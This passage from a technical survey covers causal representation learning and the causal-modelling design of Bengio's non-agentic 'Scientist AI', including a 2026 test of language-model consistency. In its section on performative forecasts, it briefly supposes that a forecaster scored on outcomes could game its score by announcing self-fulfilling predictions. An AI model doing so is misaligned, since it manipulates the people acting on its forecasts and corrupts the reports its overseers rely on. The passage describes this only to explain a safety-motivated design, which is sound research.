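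Paired images are hard to obtain. A biologist who knocks out a gene, for example, usually gets one population of cells with the gene and another without it, rather than the same cell before and after. The other paper, *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022), requires only separate datasets: one collected without interventions, plus one for each latent variable, collected while an intervention $do(z_i = z^*)$ holds that variable at a fixed value.

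The proof has two steps. The first assumes that the true decoder is a polynomial that never maps two different latent states to the same observation, and that the learner uses a polynomial decoder of the same degree. With one latent variable $z$ and a decoder of degree two, perfect reconstruction requires both the learned variable $\hat z$ and its square to be polynomials in $z$ of degree at most two. If $\hat z$ had degree two, its square would have degree four, so $\hat z$ must be linear in $z$. With several latent variables, the same reasoning gives $\hat z = Mz + c$ again.

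The second step constrains one learned variable, $\hat z_k$, to be constant across the dataset in which an intervention fixed $z_i$. Since $\hat z_k$ is a weighted sum of the true variables, and the others still vary in every direction, their weights must be zero. That leaves $\hat z_k = e z_i + b$, the true variable up to scale and shift. This works even when the fixed variable and its value are unknown.

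With data from polynomial decoders and one intervention per variable, the average correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00. Recovering the variables from images of two balls was harder. The program that draws the images is not a polynomial, and for general decoders the paper proves only approximate recovery, given enough interventions on each variable. The average correlation for the images was between 0.33 and 0.43 with one intervention per variable and between 0.77 and 0.88 with five. Using up to nine helped little.

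The theorem relies less on causality than the paper's title suggests. It needs datasets in which one variable stays fixed, and Ahuja and colleagues point out that selecting ordinary images with the same background colour would work as well as an intervention. Both papers recover variables but not the causal arrows between them, so a learner would still need another method to connect them. The first paper also leaves out the later effects of a nudge, such as a ball rolling off a table.

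### Building modules into the network

Another approach is to design a network whose parts might come to match separate mechanisms, though there is no proof that they will. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues did this in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), a paper that Bengio and Schölkopf jointly supervised. They split a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, into several modules, each with its own parameters. At each step, the modules compete to read the input. Only the few modules to which the input is most relevant update their memories, and these can also read from the other modules.

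In one test, the network had to read a short string of characters, wait through a run of blank inputs, and then reproduce the string. The group trained on gaps of 50 blanks and tested on gaps of 200. The modular network's error stayed at 0.00, while a standard recurrent network (an LSTM) had an error of at least 3.56 and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had 0.54. The advantage was less consistent on another task, recognising handwritten digits at a higher resolution than in training. At 19 by 19 pixels, the best modular network scored 73% and the Transformer 52%, but a version with one more active module per step scored only 43%. These results show that the modules help with certain shifts between training and test data. Goyal and colleagues did not compare the modules with a known causal model, so it remains unclear whether any module corresponds to a mechanism in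 the world.

### A test with real light

Researchers usually test methods for finding causal variables on synthetic data that fit the methods' own assumptions. For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a physical test, a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, light sensors and two rotating polarising filters. The five variables to recover are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set these themselves, so they know the true values. The images contain enough information to recover all five, since an ordinary network trained with labels could do so.

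Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, and none recovered the variables consistently. The first, by Buchholz and co-workers, learns from interventions, like the method in the second Ahuja paper. On the real images, its average correlation with the true variables was 0.285, and five runs from different random starts gave very different causal graphs. On images from a simulator of the same tunnel, the correlation was 0.891. The main difference is that the simulator has no noise, whereas a real lamp flickers and real sensors make errors. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to such noise. They did not test Ahuja's methods, which may well have the same weakness because they also assume that the latent variables determine the image exactly.

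A method that extracts the information two instruments share recovered the light colours from the camera and the light sensors. It could not recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, although each angle sensor measures its angle almost directly. The third method, which learns from sequences of interventions over time, failed on both real and simulated data. Noise does not explain these two failures, but the network design or the amount of data may.

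The test used one device and one method from each family. It covers only the step from variables to measurements, because the experimenters chose how the five inputs depended on each other. Still, the tunnel is much simpler than a street or a living cell, so a method that fails on the tunnel is unlikely to work on either.

### Large models without causal variables

Meanwhile, large models have become capable, and more robust than their predecessors, without anyone building causal variables into them. This strengthens the objection, which Schölkopf and colleagues considered in 2021, that nobody needs to look for causal variables if the training data is broad enough.

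Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model. Their agent sees part of its environment, makes a decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. They prove that if the agent decides optimally under a large enough set of shifts, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff.

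Suppose, for example, that an agent gains 1 by carrying an umbrella in the rain, loses 1 by carrying it on a dry day, and gets 0 if it leaves the umbrella at home. It should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half. Now suppose someone makes it rain with probability $m$, otherwise leaves the weather alone, and tells the agent this. If the natural chance of rain is 0.3, the new chance is $m + 0.3(1 - m)$, which exceeds one half when $m$ is above $2/7$. An observer who sees the agent change its decision at this threshold can calculate the natural chance of rain from it. If the threshold changes when someone also sets the air pressure, air pressure affects rain. By repeating this for different variables and interventions, the observer can recover the whole model.

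The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent has to do well under all mixtures of *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing it or shifting it by a set amount. The interventions must cover every variable in the environment. The best decision has to depend on the environment's distribution, and the decision must not change the parts of the environment that affect the payoff. This last condition fits a classifier or a forecaster but excludes most robots, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof does not need it. The result also fails in some rare, finely tuned environments. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model that may miss weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

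The theorem supports implicit causal knowledge. It implies that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, whatever the agent's architecture, but not that the network has a separate part for each variable or mechanism. Explicit structure can emerge without anyone designing it. Richens and Everitt cite Li and co-workers (2022), who trained a language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. But this evidence comes from one small game, and the theorem does not require explicit structure to emerge.

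Richens and Everitt see their result as a justification for causal representation learning, since any method that achieves such robustness has to learn a causal model. The result equally supports training a large model on varied data, because if that produces robustness, the model must have learned the causal structure too. But the theorem also implies that when the training data are consistent with either direction of a causal arrow, as a single dataset of rain and umbrellas is, no model of any size can guarantee good decisions under all these shifts without further assumptions. The data must contain interventions or other changes that reveal the direction.

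The theorem does not establish that today's large models have complete causal models, because nobody has shown that they meet its conditions. An agent that is robust to fewer shifts may need to know less. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. It proves that an agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally without learning how its actions change the environment.

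The theorem also does not solve the problem of finding the variables. To extract the causal model from an agent, the observer has to intervene on the environment's variables one by one, and so must already know what they are.

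## Causal models in Scientist AI

A dataset, such as counts of storks and births, often fits several causal graphs equally well. In his later work, Bengio has the learner estimate how probable each graph is rather than pick one. This work began with a method for sampling small causal graphs, and Scientist AI extends the idea to theories about the world in general.

### Sampling whole graphs

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a graph $G$ given data $D$ is proportional to the score

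$$R(G) = P(G)\,P(D \mid G)$$

where $P(G)$ is the graph's prior plausibility and $P(D \mid G)$ is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over the mechanisms it could have. Scoring one graph is easy in standard cases, but five variables already allow 29,281 graphs, and with many more variables nobody can score them all.

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022), Deleu, Góis and colleagues, with Yoshua Bengio as last author, trained a GFlowNet to sample from the posterior over graphs without scoring every graph. A GFlowNet is a network that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and co-workers introduced GFlowNets in 2021 and used them to build molecules.

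To build a graph, the network starts with no arrows. At each step it either stops or adds one arrow, and a filter rules out any arrow that would close a loop. Let $G'$ be a graph with one more arrow than $G$. Training pushes the network to satisfy, for every such pair,

$$R(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')\,P_\theta(\text{stop} \mid G) = R(G)\,P_\theta(G' \mid G)\,P_\theta(\text{stop} \mid G')$$

The $P_\theta$ terms are the network's probabilities of stopping or of adding that arrow. $P_B(G \mid G')$ is a fixed probability of stepping back from $G'$ to $G$, for example one divided by the number of arrows in $G'$. This term accounts for the different orders in which the network can add the same arrows. If the equation holds for every pair, the network's probability of stopping at each graph equals that graph's posterior probability.

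In an example with two variables, rain and umbrellas, suppose the graph with no arrow scores 1 and each graph with one arrow scores 4.5. The two directions score the same because Deleu and colleagues' scores treat them equally when the data contain no interventions. The network should then stop at once with probability 0.1 and add each arrow with probability 0.45. After adding one arrow it has to stop, because the other would close a loop. Both sides of the equation equal 0.45. These samples show that the data do not determine the arrow's direction, whereas a method that returned only the best graph would have to choose a direction arbitrarily.

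With five variables, the group could compare the network's estimates with the exact posterior. Across 20 true graphs, with 100 data points each, the network's probabilities for individual arrows and paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. In simulations with 20 and 50 variables, it was competitive with other methods, though its results varied more at 50.

They also tested the network on real measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, using a graph from earlier biological research as the reference. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every arrow in the reference graph ranks above every other possible arrow. The network scored 0.54 on 853 measurements from a single experimental condition, and none of the six rival methods scored above 0.55. The network scored 0.70 on 5,400 measurements, which included six conditions where biologists had perturbed the cells with chemicals. An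 exact calculation by other researchers had reached 0.82. Interventions probably account for much of the improvement, but the second dataset was also larger and coarser, and the reference graph may be incomplete.

The group supplied the variables in all of these tests and left latent variables for later work. Training also became harder as the dataset grew, because with more data a single arrow can change a graph's score enormously. This is a problem for a system that should learn from a lot of data. A graph also needs mechanisms to predict anything, and *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the method to sample the mechanisms' parameters along with the arrows.

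### Averaging over causal theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, cite both GFlowNet papers as evidence that networks can generate causal models and sample them from an approximate posterior. Their Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* proposes causal theories that explain the data, and favours those that fit well and are short. The prior falls exponentially with a theory's length, so if each extra bit halves it, a theory that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. An *inference machine*, a second network, answers questions by approximating the average over theories:

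$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer and $T$ a theory. The network has to approximate this sum because there are far too many theories to compute it exactly.

Suppose that only the two graphs with an arrow between rain and umbrellas remain, with equal posterior probability, and the question is how likely rain is if everyone is given an open umbrella. The answer is 0.30 if rain causes umbrellas and would be 0.79 if umbrellas caused rain, so the average is about 0.55. A model trained in the ordinary way may settle on either graph, since both fit the past data equally well, and then give that graph's answer as if it were certain. The average is also wrong, but it is closer to the correct 0.30 than 0.79 is, and the gap between the two answers shows that the data have not settled which graph is right.

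Bengio and colleagues want to average over theories mainly for safety. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the averaged estimate should include that risk. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake shared by every theory that the world model proposes.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that explicit theories should reduce the need for real data. Once the world model has learned from observations, it can generate simulated examples to train the inference machine. In support, they note that a few scientific principles can explain a wide range of observations, and that people learn to write about as well as ChatGPT from far less text. The 2021 overview makes a similar efficiency argument, and neither is backed by an experiment. Bengio and colleagues concede that systems with explicit models have done best in games, where programmers supply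 the rules, and generally less well where the system has to learn the model. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the GFlowNet methods scale beyond short theories about single domains. In tests by Scherrer and colleagues, the causal models' lead in average prediction mostly disappeared once training data were plentiful, which is another reason for caution.

### Statements as causal variables

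In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define each variable in the causal model as a statement in language, mathematics or code that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". These variables form a structural causal model. The model cannot list a mechanism for each of infinitely many variables, so it is a program that takes a statement and returns its mechanism. A network called the Predictor learns to approximate the posterior probability of one statement given others.

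Most training data would be text people have written, which may be false. The design therefore records a statement from an ordinary source as an event, "this person asserted X on this date", and reserves the plain form "X" for measurements, proofs, the results of computations, and hypotheses. Whenever someone asserts X, the system has to include the truth of X among the latent variables that might explain the assertion.

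In this scheme, a text message that says "it's raining" is an effect of rain, just as an open umbrella is. If people send it 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it is dry, one message raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.79, and a second, independent message raises it to 0.97. If the second sender copied the first, the probability stays at 0.79. If the only message comes from a stranger who was paid to send it whatever the weather, the probability remains 0.30. A system that only imitated text would not need to distinguish these cases.

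The design relies on facts being the main causes of what people assert. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is likely because a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain many separate reports, and because facts constrain one another in a way that assertions do not. This seems plausible for chemistry but less so for rumours or propaganda, where a shared belief may explain the text better than the truth does. The group treat the claim as an assumption to test, for example by inspecting which explanations the system proposes.

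Compared with the earlier work on images, the design appears to avoid much of the problem of finding variables. Ahuja's methods had to recover the position of a ball from pixels, whereas "the ball is on the table" is already a candidate variable, and people have spent centuries choosing words for things that matter. But the network's variable for "X is true" might really track "educated people would say X", which would fit most text almost equally well. This is another form of the identifiability problem. The group accept that skill with language does not guarantee the intended meaning. They expect the network to learn it because it has to fit paraphrases, contradictions and direct measurements all at once, but they offer an argument for this rather than a proof like those for Ahuja's methods.

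The paper's references also show which parts of Bengio's earlier work carried over. The paper cites the 2021 overview to support the claim that facts give compact causal explanations, and Deleu and colleagues for an early implementation. It does not cite the 2019 paper on adaptation speed.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

To let the system predict the future from past data, the 2026 design requires every future variable to share its mechanism with some past variable. This is stricter than the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which allows a few mechanisms to change. If a new law alters how people behave, for example, the model has to treat "the law is in force" as a variable whose value has changed, while the rule for how people respond to laws stays fixed. This works only if the model contains such a variable and its effects appear in past data.

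The system's answers are among the causes of future events. Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the Predictor's probability for $y$ given $x$, and $\tilde{Q}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the system releases. The design treats a release as an intervention, $do(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)$. If the Predictor treated it as ordinary evidence, the released value might change its probabilities for whatever led the system to choose that value. As an intervention, the release changes the probabilities of later events but not of earlier ones.

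Bengio and colleagues mention a price forecast that moves the market. Suppose that a share has a 50% chance of rising this week if the system says nothing, and that announcing a probability $q$ changes the chance to $0.4 + 0.3q$ because investors react. Announcing 0.5 makes the true chance 0.55, so the forecast is out of date as soon as people read it. A forecast that remains correct after its release has to satisfy

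$$q = Q(y \mid x,\, do(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q))$$

which here means $q = 0.4 + 0.3q$, or about 0.57.

Training teaches the Predictor to estimate such effects but never rewards it for causing them. A forecaster scored on actual outcomes could raise its score by announcing whatever was easiest to make come true. If people later record the effects of releasing a prediction, that record can be added to the dataset for a future training run as an ordinary observation, but it cannot affect the current run.

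Some questions have more than one consistent answer. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a startup whose chance of success would become 10%, 80% or 90% if the system announced that figure, since investors act on what they read. Picking one of these figures means making a decision about the company. The 2026 design leaves the choice to separate code that must follow explicit, audited criteria. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range, fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. For the share, the range would run from 0.50 (the chance with no announcement) to 0.57. This assumes that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual values would provoke.

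### Proofs and assumptions

The 2026 paper proves several results about the Predictor's accuracy, but they depend on assumptions that do most of the work.

| Assumption | What it requires | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A correct model is available | At least one model the system can express gives the true probabilities | Language and code can express every known scientific theory |
| The data are informative | As the data grow, they tell as much about the causal model as all observable variables together would | None; it is a condition on how people collect data |
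| Facts dominate | The most probable models explain assertions largely by facts | One fact can explain many assertions |
| Training converges | With enough computation, the Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all questions it receives | The posterior is the only minimum of the training objective |

One result is that confident errors become rare if training closes nearly all gaps between the Predictor and the posterior, as the last assumption states. A confident error here means that the Predictor gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%, so each one requires a gap of more than five percentage points. The proof is sound, but it does not show that a real network would converge, since training may not find the minimum even if it is unique. The posterior itself can also be wrong when the data are poor. The paper's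 safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor behind a guardrail that blocks risky answers, but it needs further assumptions.

### Learning causes without acting

One objection to the Scientist AI plan is that an AI that never acts would seem unable to learn causal models if, as the stork example suggests, passive data is not enough to distinguish cause from effect.

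The premise is right, but the learner does not have to be the one who intervenes. The method of Ke and colleagues learned from changes that somebody else had made. Deleu and colleagues did the same with real protein data, which biologists had published years earlier after perturbing the cells. The written record also describes clinical trials, policy changes and accidents, but it is harder to use than laboratory data. Deleu and colleagues assumed that they knew which protein each chemical affected, and that it affected no other. A news report about a new policy seldom gives that much detail, and several things may have changed at once.

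When existing records can't settle a question, the system could propose an experiment for people to carry out, a use that the 2025 paper also describes. In the umbrella case, the two graphs make different predictions about what would happen if everyone were given an open umbrella. One dry day after the handout would raise the probability that rain causes umbrellas from 0.50 to 0.77, and three dry days would raise it to 0.98. The system can find such a test by comparing its theories' predictions, without favoring any particular result.

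The 2026 paper discusses the related worry that an AI must run experiments and use tools to be competitive. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or separate, audited software can do this, while the Predictor only receives the results as information. Their argument doesn't cover training the Predictor on the consequences of its actions, or the safety of agents built around it. An AI that could experiment freely might well learn faster.

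Even so, some causal models would stay indistinguishable. The group's example is whether mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds or the reverse. This ambiguity is harmless because nobody can change one without changing the other. Ambiguity is more serious when an experiment could settle the question but nobody has run it, or could run it ethically. The assumption of informative data does not help here, since it covers only what the observable variables can reveal. The system should report uncertainty on such questions.

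### A consistency test of current models

Scientist AI can answer a question directly, or it can go through a latent variable $z$ and average. A Predictor that matched the posterior would give the same answer both ways:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In October, Potash tested whether seven current language models are consistent in this sense (*Latent Coherence*, 2026). None of them had the training that Scientist AI calls for. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right. It has to estimate the chance of closure, the chance that a certain source is careful, and the chance of closure both if that source is careful and if it is careless. Each question goes to the model separately, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. The correct values satisfy $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$.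 If a model's other estimates implied a 0.307 chance of closure but its direct answer was 0.40, the gap would be 0.41 in log-odds, the scale Potash used.

Over 90 items, the average gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.08) and Claude Opus 5.5 (0.12) and largest for Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.37). The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gaps were close to zero on simple synthetic items that stated every number. They were largest when a model had to use verbal evidence to judge a claim made of several linked parts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku. In four models, though only slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol, some inconsistency persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers would not remove it.

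Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, so the gap is a useful warning sign. Going through the latent variable reduced the average error in only three of the seven models, and only slightly. This evidence is indirect because Scientist AI would be trained for consistency and would not start from an ordinary language model. But it does show that averaging over latent explanations helps only if the probabilities being averaged are good.

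Only five of the items that all seven models answered were causal. One involved 300 batteries from two production lines, some of which technicians had charged slowly and others fast. Of the slowly charged batteries, 67% kept their capacity. If every battery were charged slowly, the figure would be 60.5%, because technicians had used slow charging mostly on the line whose batteries lasted better with it. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67% instead of 60.5%, although it got every part of the correct calculation right. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. The other causal answers were almost perfectly consistent, but each item supplied the variables, the relevant causal assumptions and a full table of counts, so the models had to calculate the effect of an intervention but not discover what causes what.
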